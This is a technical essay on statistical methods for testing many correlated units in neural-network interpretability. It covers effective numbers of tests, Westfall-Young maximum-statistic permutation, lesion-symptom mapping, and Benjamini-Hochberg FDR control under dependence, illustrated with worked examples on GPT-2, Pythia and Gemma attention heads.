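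For sparse autoencoder latents, much depends on which ones fire together. If two latents are each active on a fraction p of prompts, both are active on a fraction q, and ablating each one has a constant effect whenever it is active, the correlation between their effects is

(q − p²) / (p(1 − p))

when the two effects have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, the correlation has the same size but is negative.

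Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a small autoencoder on GPT-2 small with 1,024 latents, of which about 87 were active on each input, so the average latent was active on about 8.5% of inputs. If two such latents share half of the prompts that activate them, their effects have a correlation of about 0.45. If they are always active together, the correlation is 1. Munigety also found latents that respond to particular names. Ablating one lowered the logit difference by about 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had almost no effect on the others. With 16 equally common names, the effects of two latents for different names would have a correlation of −1/15, or about −0.07, because no prompt has both names as its answer.

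### Heads that oppose each other

Stronger negative correlations could come from heads that work against each other. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two heads (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11) that attend to names as the copying heads do but push the output away from those names. They call these *negative name mover heads* and speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

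Munigety patched the heads again and found that head 9 in layer 9 restored 1.02 times the gap between the corrupted and clean runs, while head 7 in layer 10 had an effect of −0.54. Head 7 opposes the name during a normal run, so Munigety is wrong to call it a backup head. In the original circuit, backup heads copy the name only after the usual copying heads are knocked out.

Effects with opposite signs can be positively or negatively correlated across prompts. Suppose a copying head has effects of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on three prompts. If an opposing head has effects of −0.4, −0.5 and −0.6 on the same prompts, the correlation is −1, but if those effects are in the reverse order, it is +1. The averages are the same in both cases, so Munigety's patching results, which are averages, don't show which pattern these two heads follow. A negative correlation is plausible, because the opposing head has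 more to suppress when the copying head has a larger effect.

Wang found the same kind of opposition in three Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule from one of two families, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang selected heads that responded to the example labels and divided them into *writers*, which support the right label, and *cancellers*, which oppose it. Setting the cancellers to zero improved accuracy for both families in all three models, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points on 500 new prompts.

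Cancellation was clearest in Pythia-410M on rules such as "the two numbers add up to more than 7". The outcome was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label.

| Heads set to zero | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | −0.248 | −0.323 to −0.175 |
| Cancellers | +0.288 | +0.200 to +0.376 |
| Both | +0.002 | −0.068 to +0.071 |

The separate effects add up to 0.040, so the average interaction between the two groups is only about −0.04. A researcher who tested the groups together would conclude that these heads have little effect.

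Wang doesn't report how the effects correlate across prompts, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate. If the effects add up on every prompt, the variance of the joint effect is the sum of the two separate variances plus twice their covariance. The width of each interval is proportional to the standard error, so the correlation is about

(0.139² − 0.148² − 0.176²) / (2 × 0.148 × 0.176) = −0.64

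The same calculation gives −0.58 to −0.69 in four of the other settings and −0.98 in the last. I trust the sign more than the size, because −0.98 suggests that the effects don't add up exactly on every prompt. These are also correlations between whole groups, and single heads could be much less correlated.

Two-sided tests on two heads give false positives together equally often whether the correlation is positive or negative, because a large effect counts in either direction. The sign does matter for one-sided tests and for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, whose guarantee extends to a particular kind of positive dependence. Opposing heads also complicate ranking by absolute effect. When Wang took the 20 heads with the largest effects in each setting, they included 9 of the 14 cancellers and 1 of the 27 writers under one family of rules, and 1 of the 13 cancellers and 16 of the 27 writers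 under the other.

### Estimating the correlations

A researcher who has kept the table of effects, in which each column is a unit, can estimate the correlations without running the model again:

1. Subtract each column's average from its entries.
2. Divide each column by its standard deviation.
3. For each pair of columns, multiply the entries row by row, add up the products and divide by n − 1, where n is the number of prompts.

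The result is a correlation matrix with one row and one column per unit. The first step removes each unit's average effect, so the method works even if some units have real effects. If prompts share templates, the researcher should sum each column's deviations within each template after the first step. To get the correlation between two units, they then multiply the two units' totals for each template, add up the products, and divide by the square root of the product of the two units' sums of squared totals. This matches the clustered standard error, but 15 templates give only 15 totals per unit.

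The matrix should contain the correlations between the tests themselves. R Documentation's *Estimate the Effective Number of Tests* suggests using the correlations between the variables as a stand-in, which helps geneticists who have no access to the raw data. In a network, the variables would be activations, but two heads with similar activations can have different effects. The prompts should also come from the task under test. Wang found that one group of cancellers supported the right answer in an antonym task, where setting the group to zero lowered that answer's logit by 1.56.

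With 144 heads and 500 prompts, the correlation estimates are usable but noisy. Each of the 10,296 pairwise correlations has a standard error of about 0.045 if the heads are independent. The errors are easiest to see in the correlation matrix's *eigenvalues*, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each of 144 uncorrelated patterns. For independent heads, every true eigenvalue is 1, but the estimated ones would range from about 0.2 to 2.4.

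With 32,768 latents and the same 500 prompts, the researcher has 16 million measurements from which to estimate 537 million correlations. A correlation matrix estimated from 500 prompts has at most 499 eigenvalues above zero. At least 32,269 of its 32,768 eigenvalues will therefore be zero even if the latents are independent, which makes the latents appear far more redundant than they are.

One remedy is to shrink all the estimated correlations towards zero. Another is Millstein and Kawaguchi's R function *meff.jm*, which shuffles the data to estimate how large the top eigenvalues become by chance and counts only the excess as real correlation. Neither remedy can recover fine detail that 500 prompts don't contain.

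### How geneticists count correlated tests

Geneticists have long had to deal with correlated tests. A genome-wide association study tests a huge number of common single-letter variants in people's DNA for links to a trait such as a disease. People inherit DNA in long stretches, so neighbouring variants tend to occur together, which geneticists call *linkage disequilibrium*. If one variant has a small p-value by chance, its neighbours probably will too.

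The human genome contains roughly ten million common variants. Because many of these variants are correlated, geneticists estimated that testing all of them in people of European ancestry is equivalent to about a million independent tests. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 × 10⁻⁸, the standard threshold for genome-wide significance. Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, describe this threshold as only "loosely" based on the Bonferroni correction and relate it to the roughly one million variants that a typical study measures.

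That million is an *effective number of tests*, the number of independent tests that would need the same FWER threshold as the correlated tests. Researchers can reuse the threshold because correlations between variants are similar across studies of the same population and kinds of variants. Interpretability researchers can't adopt a standard threshold, because the correlations between units depend on the model, the task and the replacement value.

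Researchers can estimate an effective number of tests for each search. *A Simple Correction for Multiple Testing for Single-Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Linkage Disequilibrium* (Nyholt, 2004) proposed calculating it from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, as a quick alternative to permutation tests. If all m tests are independent, every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective number should be m. If all the tests are identical, one eigenvalue is m, the others are 0, and the effective number should be 1. Nyholt's formula and two later ones, by Li and Ji and by Galwey, agree in both cases but disagree when the tests are partly correlated.

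### Three formulas and 144 heads

Suppose the effects of any two heads in the same layer of GPT-2 small have a correlation of 0.5, and heads in different layers are uncorrelated. The pattern in which all 12 heads in a layer move together has an eigenvalue of 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5. The layer's other 11 patterns, in which some heads move up as others move down, each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The 12 layers together have 12 eigenvalues of 6.5 and 132 of 0.5, which add up to 144.

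Nyholt's formula uses the variance of the eigenvalues:

effective number = 1 + (m − 1) × (1 − Var(λ)/m)

The squared distances of the eigenvalues from their average of 1 add up to 12 × 5.5² + 132 × 0.5² = 396, so their variance is 396/143 = 2.77. The effective number of tests is 1 + 143 × (1 − 2.77/144), or about 141.

Galwey's formula uses the square roots of the eigenvalues:

effective number = (Σ√λ)² / Σλ

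The square roots add up to 12 × 2.550 + 132 × 0.707 = 123.9. Squaring this and dividing by 144 gives about 107.

Li and Ji count 1 for every eigenvalue of at least 1 and add the fractional part of every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 6.5 counts as 1.5 and an eigenvalue of 0.5 counts as 0.5. With 12 eigenvalues of 6.5 and 132 of 0.5, the effective number of tests is 12 × 1.5 + 132 × 0.5 = 84.

In this simple case, we can calculate the true FWER for any threshold. Each head's z-score behaves like √0.5 times a random number shared by its layer plus √0.5 times a random number of its own, so we average the FWER over the possible values of the shared number. The table assumes two-sided tests, normally distributed z-scores, and no real effects.

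| Method | Effective number | Threshold | True FWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 144 | 0.000347 | 4.3% |
| Nyholt | 141 | 0.000354 | 4.4% |
| Galwey | 107 | 0.000469 | 5.7% |
| Li and Ji | 84 | 0.000595 | 7.2% |

A threshold of about 0.0004 would give an FWER of exactly 5%, which corresponds to an effective number of tests of about 127. Nyholt's formula is slightly too strict here and the other two are too lenient. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the Bonferroni correction is only slightly too strict, because two moderately correlated tests rarely both produce p-values below 0.0004 by chance. In the earlier example with ten small p-values, the fourth head, at 0.00035, would pass under all three formulas, but the fifth, at 0.0011, would not pass under any of them. Holm's procedure gave the same four heads without needing correlations.

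### What the disagreement implies

The formulas disagree because each reduces the 144 eigenvalues to one number differently, and none directly calculates the chance of a false positive. Nyholt's formula also depends on how the researcher groups the tests. Applied to one layer at a time, it gives 9.25 effective tests per layer, or 111 in total, although treating the layers separately should make no difference because they are uncorrelated.

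Li and Ji's formula can give quite different results for nearly equal correlations. With a correlation of 0.45 within each layer, the largest eigenvalues are 5.95 and the effective number of tests is 96. With a correlation of 0.46, the largest eigenvalues are 6.06, so their fractional part drops from 0.95 to 0.06 and the effective number falls to 84. A small error in estimating the correlation can therefore change the significance threshold noticeably.

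The estimates also depend on which correlation matrix is used. R Documentation describes how to convert the correlations between test statistics into correlations between two-sided p-values. A correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.17, because two-sided p-values do not depend on the direction of an effect. The effective number of tests then becomes about 144 for Nyholt, 137 for Galwey and 132 for Li and Ji. All three estimates are now much closer together, and they are cautious because they are above 127.

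Cinar and Viechtbauer found similar disagreements in real genetic data. For a gene with 23 variants, the effective number was 20 with Nyholt's formula, 15 with Li and Ji's and 13 with Galwey's. The gene's corrected p-values were 0.060, 0.045 and 0.039 respectively, so it was significant at the 5% level with Li and Ji's and Galwey's formulas but not with Nyholt's.

They then simulated studies of 30,910 genes with no real effects, using the genotypes of 102 people. With Li and Ji's formula, the false positive rate averaged the intended 5%, but it varied widely between genes and was well above 5% for some. Some of the variation may come from the small sample, since one gene had 3,178 variants. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* also found that the formula agreed well with simulations. Even if the formula is right on average across thousands of genes, it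 can be wrong for a particular network.

The formulas are least reliable when units outnumber prompts. With 32,768 independent latents and 500 prompts, Galwey's formula gives an effective number of at most 499, because only 499 eigenvalues are above zero. The threshold would be about 0.0001, and the search would produce 3.3 false positives on average if no latent had an effect. Nyholt's formula would give about 32,700 from the same matrix. This is close to the true number, 32,768, mainly because correlation barely changes the formula's result.

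An effective number of tests therefore roughly describes how much the tests overlap, but is a poor basis for a threshold. A researcher with the full table of effects can instead repeatedly flip the signs of all the effects for a prompt together, recording the largest test statistic each time. This preserves the correlations between tests without estimating them.

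## Controlling the chance of any false positive when tests are dependent

Flipping signs together and recording the largest statistic is an example of the *maximum-statistic* method, which Westfall and Young set out in 1993 and Holmes and colleagues introduced to brain imaging three years later. Nichols and Holmes (2002), in *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging*, then explained it to imaging researchers with worked examples. For a table of effects with one row per prompt and one column per unit, the steps are:

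1. Compute a test statistic for every unit, such as t.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On tails, reverse the sign of every effect in that prompt's row.
3. Recompute all the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Use the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

For a two-sided test, the researcher records the largest absolute value. If prompts share templates, they toss one coin per template.

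If no unit has an effect, the real table is like one more random flip, so its largest statistic has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A false positive occurs only when that happens, so the FWER is also about 5%. The researcher must keep only the largest statistic from each flip, because pooling all 144 heads' statistics would give the threshold for a single test, which about seven heads would pass by chance.

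A unit's *adjusted p-value* is the share of flips in which the largest statistic is at least as large as the unit's own, counting the real table as one of the flips. The researcher compares it with 0.05, not 0.05/144. With 10 templates, the smallest possible adjusted p-value is about 0.002, so a head can pass even though 10 templates were too few for a Bonferroni correction. A few thousand flips are enough for any number of units, since with 5,000 flips an adjusted p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.003.

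### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose five prompts give these effects for three units, and the researcher is looking only for positive effects.

| Unit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are 32 sign patterns. Flipping only prompt 3, for example, changes the sums to 6, −1 and 3, so the researcher records 6.

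Only the original pattern has a largest sum of 12, so A's adjusted p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. B's sum reaches 3 in eight patterns, so its unadjusted p-value is 8/32. C's sum reaches 3 in four patterns where B's does not, and A's reaches 3 in three patterns where neither B's nor C's does. The largest sum is therefore at least 3 in 15 patterns, and B's adjusted p-value is 15/32.

This *single-step* version compares B with a maximum that includes A, even though the researcher has already concluded that A has an effect. The *step-down* version removes each unit once it passes and compares the next one with the maximum over the units that remain. Without A, the largest sum reaches 3 in only 12 patterns, so B's adjusted p-value falls to 12/32. The procedure stops at the first unit that fails, and no unit can have a smaller adjusted p-value than a unit ranked above it.

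| Unit | Unadjusted | Bonferroni | Holm | Single-step maximum | Step-down maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/32 | 3/32 | 3/32 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| B | 8/32 | 24/32 | 16/32 | 15/32 | 12/32 |
| C | 16/32 | 1 | 16/32 | 27/32 | 16/32 |

Removing A is safe for the same reason that Holm's procedure is. If A has no effect, the study already contains a false positive, and a second one can't raise the FWER. If A has an effect, it can't be a false positive, so the threshold for the others doesn't need to account for it. *New metrics for multiple testing with correlated outcomes* describes Westfall and Young's step-down method as uniformly more powerful than the single-step one.

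The step-down version needs hardly any extra computation. For each flip, the researcher works up the ranking from the lowest-ranked unit and keeps track of the largest value seen so far, which gives every maximum in one pass. *Integration Analysis of Three Omics Data Using Penalized Regression Methods* gives this algorithm for genes, but its formula divides the count by B and can therefore produce a p-value of zero. *Permutation testing made practical for functional magnetic resonance image analysis* (Belmonte and Yurgelun-Todd, 2001) had already made the step-down test fast enough for interactive use on brain images.

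### Why every unit gets the same flips

Reversing every sign in a prompt's row leaves the product of any two effects in it unchanged, because (−a)(−b) = ab. Units whose effects rise and fall together in the real data therefore still do so after the flips. Over all 32 sign patterns, the correlation is 0.62 between the sums for A and B, and −0.44 between those for B and C.

If the researcher tossed separate coins for each unit, all these correlations would be zero, and the chance that at least one sum reaches 3 would be about 17/32 instead of 15/32. In a family of hundreds of strongly correlated units, the difference would be much larger.

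### Subset pivotality

The argument so far guarantees a 5% FWER only if no unit has an effect. Statisticians call this guarantee *weak control*. A researcher usually wants *strong control*, which keeps the FWER at 5% even if some units have effects. Westfall and Young's condition for strong control is *subset pivotality*. It requires the statistics of the units with no effect to have the same joint distribution whether or not the other units have effects.

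Sign flips give strong control if the effects of the null units are jointly symmetric, meaning that a prompt is as likely to produce any given set of effects for these units as the same set with every sign reversed. Flipping then reproduces how the null units' statistics vary by chance, regardless of the other units' effects. Units with real effects can only raise the recorded maximum, so they can only make the threshold stricter.

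The effects must be symmetric jointly, not just for each unit separately. Suppose three units always have effects of 1 or −1, each equally often, and the product of the three is always 1. Each unit's effect is symmetric, but the three are never all negative, even though flipping the signs of (1, 1, 1) gives (−1, −1, −1). Such cases are probably rare. Skewed effects are a more likely problem, and they also affect the sign-flip test on a single unit.

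Subset pivotality can fail for other kinds of hypotheses. Suppose a researcher tests whether each pair of heads has correlated effects, and shuffles each head's column separately to simulate chance results. The tests for pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) are dependent if heads 2 and 3 are correlated, which is another of the hypotheses being tested. Shuffling removes that correlation, so the threshold may be wrong if heads 2 and 3 are correlated.

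*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall--Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) points out that subset pivotality is sufficient for strong control but not necessary. It also proves that, under certain conditions, the procedure's threshold approaches the one a researcher would choose knowing the true distribution of the data. One condition is that each test depends only on a limited group of others, which is plausible for genes but less so for attention heads, which all share the same prompts. If this condition fails, the procedure may no longer be the best possible, but it still controls the FWER.

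### Standardising the statistics

The method works with raw averages, but units with noisy effects then set the threshold for all the others. Suppose the average effect has a standard error of 0.01 logits for 143 heads and 0.1 logits for one other head. That head alone pushes the one-sided threshold to at least 0.164 logits, so any other head would need an average effect more than 16 standard errors from zero to pass. *gammaMAXT*, a paper about a fast version of the test for genetics, describes such adjustments as unbalanced, because the tests don't contribute equally.

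Using t statistics fixes this. A shortcut is to divide each unit's sum by the square root of its sum of squares, which puts the units in the same order as t would. Flipping signs doesn't change the squares of the effects, so the researcher calculates each divisor only once. In the example, the divisors are √30 for A, √7 for B and √3 for C. Standardising lowers B's single-step p-value from 15/32 to 13/32 because A's large effects have less influence. The step-down value stays at 12/32.

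The shortcut also shows that a latent can be too rare to pass. If a latent is active on k prompts, its standardised sum can't exceed √k. For 32,768 independent latents, the one-sided threshold is about 4.66, so a latent active on fewer than 22 prompts can't pass.

Another way to standardise is to convert each statistic to a p-value and record the smallest p-value from each flip. This *minP* method handles units whose statistics have differently shaped distributions, but it needs far more flips. With 5,000 flips and 32,768 independent latents, more than 99% of the flips would contain some latent's most extreme value, so even a latent whose observed statistic was more extreme than in all its flips would have an adjusted p-value close to 1. *gammaMAXT* recommends the maximum statistic for large families for similar reasons.

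### How much correlation lowers the threshold

We can calculate the gain exactly if the 144 heads have normally distributed z-scores and every pair has the same correlation ρ. As in the earlier example, each z-score is √ρ times a shared random number w plus √(1 − ρ) times a number of its own. For a given w, the heads are independent, so the chance that all 144 stay below a threshold c is one head's chance raised to the power of 144. Averaging over w gives

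∫ φ(w) × Φ((c − √ρ w) / √(1 − ρ))¹⁴⁴ dw = 0.95

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it up to a given point. Solving for c gives the one-sided thresholds in the table. At a correlation of exactly 1, all the heads have the same z-score, so the threshold is the one for a single test.

| Correlation | z threshold | Equivalent p-value | Average number of false positives in a study that has any |
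|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.38 | 0.00036 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.13 | 0.00087 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.41 | 0.0080 | 23 |
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.05 | 144 |

The Bonferroni threshold is 3.39 in every row. The number of prompts needed to reach a threshold grows with the square of the threshold, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by about 15% and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about half. These reductions depend on every head being correlated with every other. When heads were correlated only within layers, as in the earlier example, a correlation of 0.5 barely changed the threshold.

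The last column shows the drawback of a lower threshold. All four thresholds give the same FWER, but false positives occur in larger groups when the tests are highly correlated. A long list of strongly correlated discoveries is therefore not much more reassuring than a single one.

Adding near-duplicate tests makes this method only slightly stricter, so the researcher can also include alternative versions of the analysis. *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* proposes this for researchers who try several analyses and report the best. For example, someone who ablates each head twice, once with zeros and once with averages, could record the maximum over all 288 statistics. If the two versions agree closely, the threshold for the statistic hardly rises, whereas Bonferroni would halve the p-value threshold.

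### Searching for symbolic heads

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a maximum-statistic test to find attention heads that follow abstract rules. Their prompts contained groups of three arbitrary tokens that followed either an ABA rule, where the third token repeats the first, or an ABB rule, where it repeats the second. The model had to complete the last group. They proposed that *abstraction heads* turn tokens into variables such as A and B, *induction heads* predict which variable comes next, and *retrieval heads* turn that variable back into a token.

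To find heads that represent variables, they patched activations between two prompts with the same tokens but different rules. Both prompts had the same correct answer, so patching a head that carried only the answer should have had no effect. A head's score was how far the patch moved the logit difference towards the answer the other rule would give. They searched for retrieval heads by keeping the rule the same and swapping the tokens in the last group.

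For the test, Yang and colleagues randomly swapped the logit differences from before and after the patch, which flips the sign of the score. They did this 5,000 times and chose a threshold so that the chance of one or more heads exceeding it was less than 5%. They don't say whether they used the same swaps for every head. If they used different swaps for each head, this removed the dependence between heads, and the threshold was probably stricter than necessary.

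They ran this test for the three kinds of head in 13 models. Each of the 39 searches had its own 5% error rate, so about two would contain a false positive if none of the heads had any effect. In the four GPT-2 models, they found very few abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for the ABB rule. This suggests that those heads are weak or absent in GPT-2, but failing to detect them doesn't prove that.

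In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) used the same kind of test to study the effect of adding examples to a prompt. Wessel flipped the sign of each prompt pair's scores 5,000 times, recorded the largest average score of any head each time, and used the 95th percentile of those values as the threshold. With ten examples in the prompt, 29 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2 2B were significant for at least one of the two rules.

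The 5% error rate doesn't apply to all 29 heads together, because they come from several searches. If Wessel tested the three kinds of head separately for each rule, there were six searches, and the chance of at least one false positive could be as high as 30%. The test also detects only positive scores, so it can't find heads that oppose the rule.

Wessel used raw averages, so a single head with large scores could raise the threshold for every head. The strongest induction head, head 0 in layer 14, had an average score of 9.02 over at most 200 pairs of prompts. Randomly flipping the signs of scores with that average produces new averages with a standard deviation of at least 9.02/√200 = 0.64. This head alone pushes the threshold to about 1.05 or higher, so a head that scored exactly 0.9 on every pair would fail despite its perfectly consistent effect. The next induction head had an average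 score of 3.66, so removing the strongest head reduces this lower limit on the threshold to about 0.43. A step-down test or t statistics might well have found more heads.

Wessel then tested the selected heads as groups. With no examples in the prompt, Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule only 1% of the time. Patching in the activations of seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 56%, while patching as many heads from outside the significant set left it below 1%. Wessel also summed the average outputs of all 29 heads, scaled up the sum and injected it into the residual stream. This raised accuracy to 86%, while injecting a random vector of the same size reduced it to zero.

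These results are strong evidence that the selected groups carry the rule. They don't show that every head in a group matters, because a group that includes a few useless heads could give the same results. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) adds some support for the general mechanism by studying networks trained from scratch on a similar task. Networks with small vocabularies and few rules relied on simple statistics at first and developed symbolic mechanisms only after more training.

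### Lesion-symptom mapping

*Lesion-symptom mapping* is the brain-imaging method most similar to ablation. Researchers use damage from strokes to work out what parts of the brain do. For each voxel, they test whether patients with damage there have worse symptoms than other patients.

The tests depend on one another because a stroke damages a continuous region. Neighbouring voxels are therefore often damaged in the same patients, and two voxels damaged in exactly the same patients give identical tests. Mirman, Landrigan and colleagues (2016), in *Corrections for multiple comparisons in voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping*, estimate informally that there may be about a tenth as many distinct patterns of damage as voxels.

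Overlapping damage also makes it hard to tell which voxel matters, because an unimportant voxel will look important if strokes usually damage it together with an important one. *Dissociable contributions of frontal and temporal brain regions to basic semantic composition* addresses this by fitting one model to all the voxels at once. A researcher who ablates one head at a time avoids the problem, since the other heads are intact. The problem would return if the researcher ablated random groups of heads and estimated each head's effect from the results.

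Mirman and colleagues compared corrections using the brain scans of 124 people with language problems after a stroke. They calculated an artificial symptom score for each person from the percentage of damage to one brain area, so that they knew the right answer. They then shuffled the scores between patients 1,000 times and left the scans unchanged. Like flipping whole rows, this preserves the dependence between voxels.

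The threshold from the largest t statistic identified the right areas reasonably well. Another method, which set a minimum size for clusters of voxels, marked regions about twice as large as the true ones. An initial version of this method mistakenly pooled all the clusters from each shuffle instead of keeping only the largest. With that mistake, between 25% and 100% of the shuffled data sets contained a false positive, depending on the voxel threshold.

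The maximum-statistic test can be too strict when no conclusion depends on a single voxel. Mirman and colleagues therefore suggest recording the v-th largest statistic from each shuffle. Using the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold gives at most a 5% chance of v or more false positives if there are no real effects. They tried this on real speech recognition scores from 99 patients.

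| v | t threshold | Voxels found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.45 | 57 |
| 10 | 5.04 | 261 |
| 100 | 4.42 | 1,527 |

Up to about 100 of the 1,527 voxels, or 6.5%, could be false positives, which would probably not change a conclusion about a whole brain region. The same approach could suit a search over 32,768 latents if the researcher can tolerate ten false positives. It is much less suitable for a list of eight heads. The researcher must also choose v in advance, or report the results for several values as Mirman and colleagues do.

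They also compared these thresholds with FDR correction. The two agreed closely for the made-up scores when all 124 patients were included, but FDR correction was usually too lenient in random subsets of 62 or 31 patients. In one subset of 31, it set a threshold of t = 4.9 and implied about two false positives among 11,429 voxels, whereas the shuffled data suggested there could be about 100. Lesion researchers still use FDR correction with small samples. *Spatial normalization for voxel-based lesion symptom mapping* describes it as part of a common setup, and *Distinct neural correlates of morphosyntactic and thematic comprehension processes in aphasia* used it with 33 patients.

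Dependence may not be the main cause of this failure. Mirman and colleagues mention that their FDR calculation did not account for sample size, which suggests that it treated t statistics as normally distributed. For t = 4.9 and 31 patients, this would make the p-value about 35 times too small. For the speech scores, where the FDR threshold was t = 4.37, the p-value would be about 2.5 times too small. The shuffled data for these scores suggested just over three times as many false positives as FDR correction implied. These errors in the p-values could therefore explain most of the gap in both cases.

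## Controlling the false discovery rate when tests are dependent

Even when every p-value is correct, dependence between tests can affect the FDR. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with iq/m however the tests are related, so whether the FDR stays below q depends on the kind of dependence.

Statisticians have proved three main results. As before, m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true, and

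c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m

which is roughly ln m + 0.58.

| Dependence between p-values | FDR of BH at level q | Upper limit for 144 heads at q = 5% | Upper limit for 32,768 latents at q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | q × m₀/m | 5% | 5% |
| Positive regression dependence | At most q × m₀/m | 5% | 5% |
| Any | At most c(m) × q × m₀/m | 27.8% | 54.9% |

Benjamini and Hochberg proved the result for independent tests in 1995, and Benjamini and Yekutieli proved the other two in 2001. Wang (2022) gives short proofs of all three in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* and notes that the bounds can't be improved in general.

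### Why dependence changes the bound

If BH makes R discoveries, each false one adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion. The FDR is the expected value of this proportion, so it equals the sum of the average amounts added by each unit with no effect.

If one such unit's p-value were zero, BH would make some number of discoveries, r. With its real p-value, the unit is a discovery only if that p-value is at most rq/m, and the list then has r units. If the tests are independent, this has probability rq/m. When it happens, the unit adds 1/r to the false discovery proportion, so on average it adds q/m, whatever r is. Summing over the m₀ null units gives a false discovery rate of q × m₀/m.

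If the tests are positively dependent, a null unit tends to have a small p-value when other units do too. A false discovery then tends to be part of a long list of discoveries, where it adds less to the false discovery proportion. This is why *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) describes BH as conservative in this case.

To bound the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence, we can divide the p-values into bands of width q/m. A unit with no effect has probability q/m of landing in each band. If its p-value is in the j-th band, it can be a discovery only if the list of discoveries has at least j units, so it adds at most 1/j to the false discovery proportion. On average, it adds at most (q/m) × c(m), where c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m.

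Two heads with no effect are enough to show the worst case. At q = 5%, BH makes a discovery if either p-value is at most 2.5% or both are at most 5%. In the worst case, the two p-values are never both below 2.5%, but whenever one is between 2.5% and 5%, so is the other. There is then a 2.5% chance that only the first p-value is below 2.5%, a 2.5% chance that only the second is, and a 2.5% chance that both are between 2.5% and 5%. Every discovery is false, so the FDR is the sum of these chances, 7.5%, which is c(2) = 1.5 times the target. Real heads are unlikely to produce this pattern, because their p-values would have to never be below 2.5% together but always fall between 2.5% and 5% together.

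### Positive regression dependence

The full name of the condition is *positive regression dependence on a subset* (PRDS), where the subset is the units with no effect. It requires that for every null unit u and every increasing set A,

P(p ∈ A | pᵤ ≤ x) never decreases as x increases

Here p is the whole list of p-values. A set of such lists is *increasing* if raising p-values in a list never removes it from the set. The lists for which BH makes fewer than five discoveries form an increasing set, because larger p-values can't produce more discoveries. In plain terms, the condition requires that a small p-value for a null unit never make large p-values elsewhere more likely. Benjamini and Yekutieli's original definition was slightly stricter, with pᵤ = x in place of pᵤ ≤ x, but the proof works with either.

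One-sided tests satisfy PRDS if the z-scores are jointly normal and no null unit is negatively correlated with any other unit. Suppose every pair of heads has a correlation of 0.5. If a null head's z-score is higher by 1, the expected z-score of every other head is higher by 0.5, and the spread around these expected values stays the same. All the other p-values therefore tend to be smaller.

PRDS can also hold when units are ranked against a shared set of reference units. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that it holds in outlier detection, where each new observation is compared with the same calibration data. If the calibration data happen to have low scores, every new observation looks more extreme, so the p-values tend to be small together.

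One-sided tests on two null heads with a correlation of −0.64, the value estimated earlier for the groups of heads that support and oppose the right label in Pythia-410M, do not satisfy PRDS. When one head's z-score is one unit higher, the other's is 0.64 lower on average, so a small p-value for one makes a large p-value for the other more likely.

Researchers disagree about how often PRDS holds. *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024) treats it as typical of brain imaging, where a false positive in one place doesn't make others less likely. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, calls it quite restrictive and notes that BH seems to work for many distributions that violate it. This is possible because PRDS is a condition on every increasing set, while BH controls the FDR as long as a single average is small enough. If a search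 violates PRDS, the proof based on PRDS doesn't apply, but the FDR may still be below q.

PRDS also doesn't help if the individual p-values are wrong. *Compound* p-values are correct on average across the null units but can be too small for some and too large for others. A researcher could get them by pooling the sign-flip results of all 144 heads into a single null distribution. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) proves that, with such p-values, BH's false discovery rate can exceed its target by a factor that grows with the logarithm of m, even under PRDS.

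### Two-sided tests and opposing heads

Most searches over units use two-sided tests, because an intervention can raise or lower the output. These tests can violate PRDS even when every correlation is positive.

Suppose the z-score of a null head has a correlation of 0.5 with the z-score of a head that has a real effect. The real head's z-score averages 4 and exceeds 3 about 84% of the time. For the null head, z-scores of 3 and −3 are equally likely and give the same two-sided p-value. If the null head's z-score is 3, the real head's expected z-score rises to 5.5, and its actual z-score almost certainly exceeds 3. If the null head's z-score is −3, the real head's expected z-score falls to 2.5, and the chance that its actual z-score exceeds 3 is only 28%. The average chance is about 64%, so in this example a small p-value for the null head makes a small p-value for the real head less likely.

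The p-values of null units are often still positively dependent among themselves. This is true, for example, if the units' z-scores are correlated only because of one shared factor, even if that factor pushes some units up and others down, because two-sided tests ignore the direction. Su proved in 2018 that positive dependence among the null units is enough to keep the FDR of BH below

q × (1 + ln(1/q))

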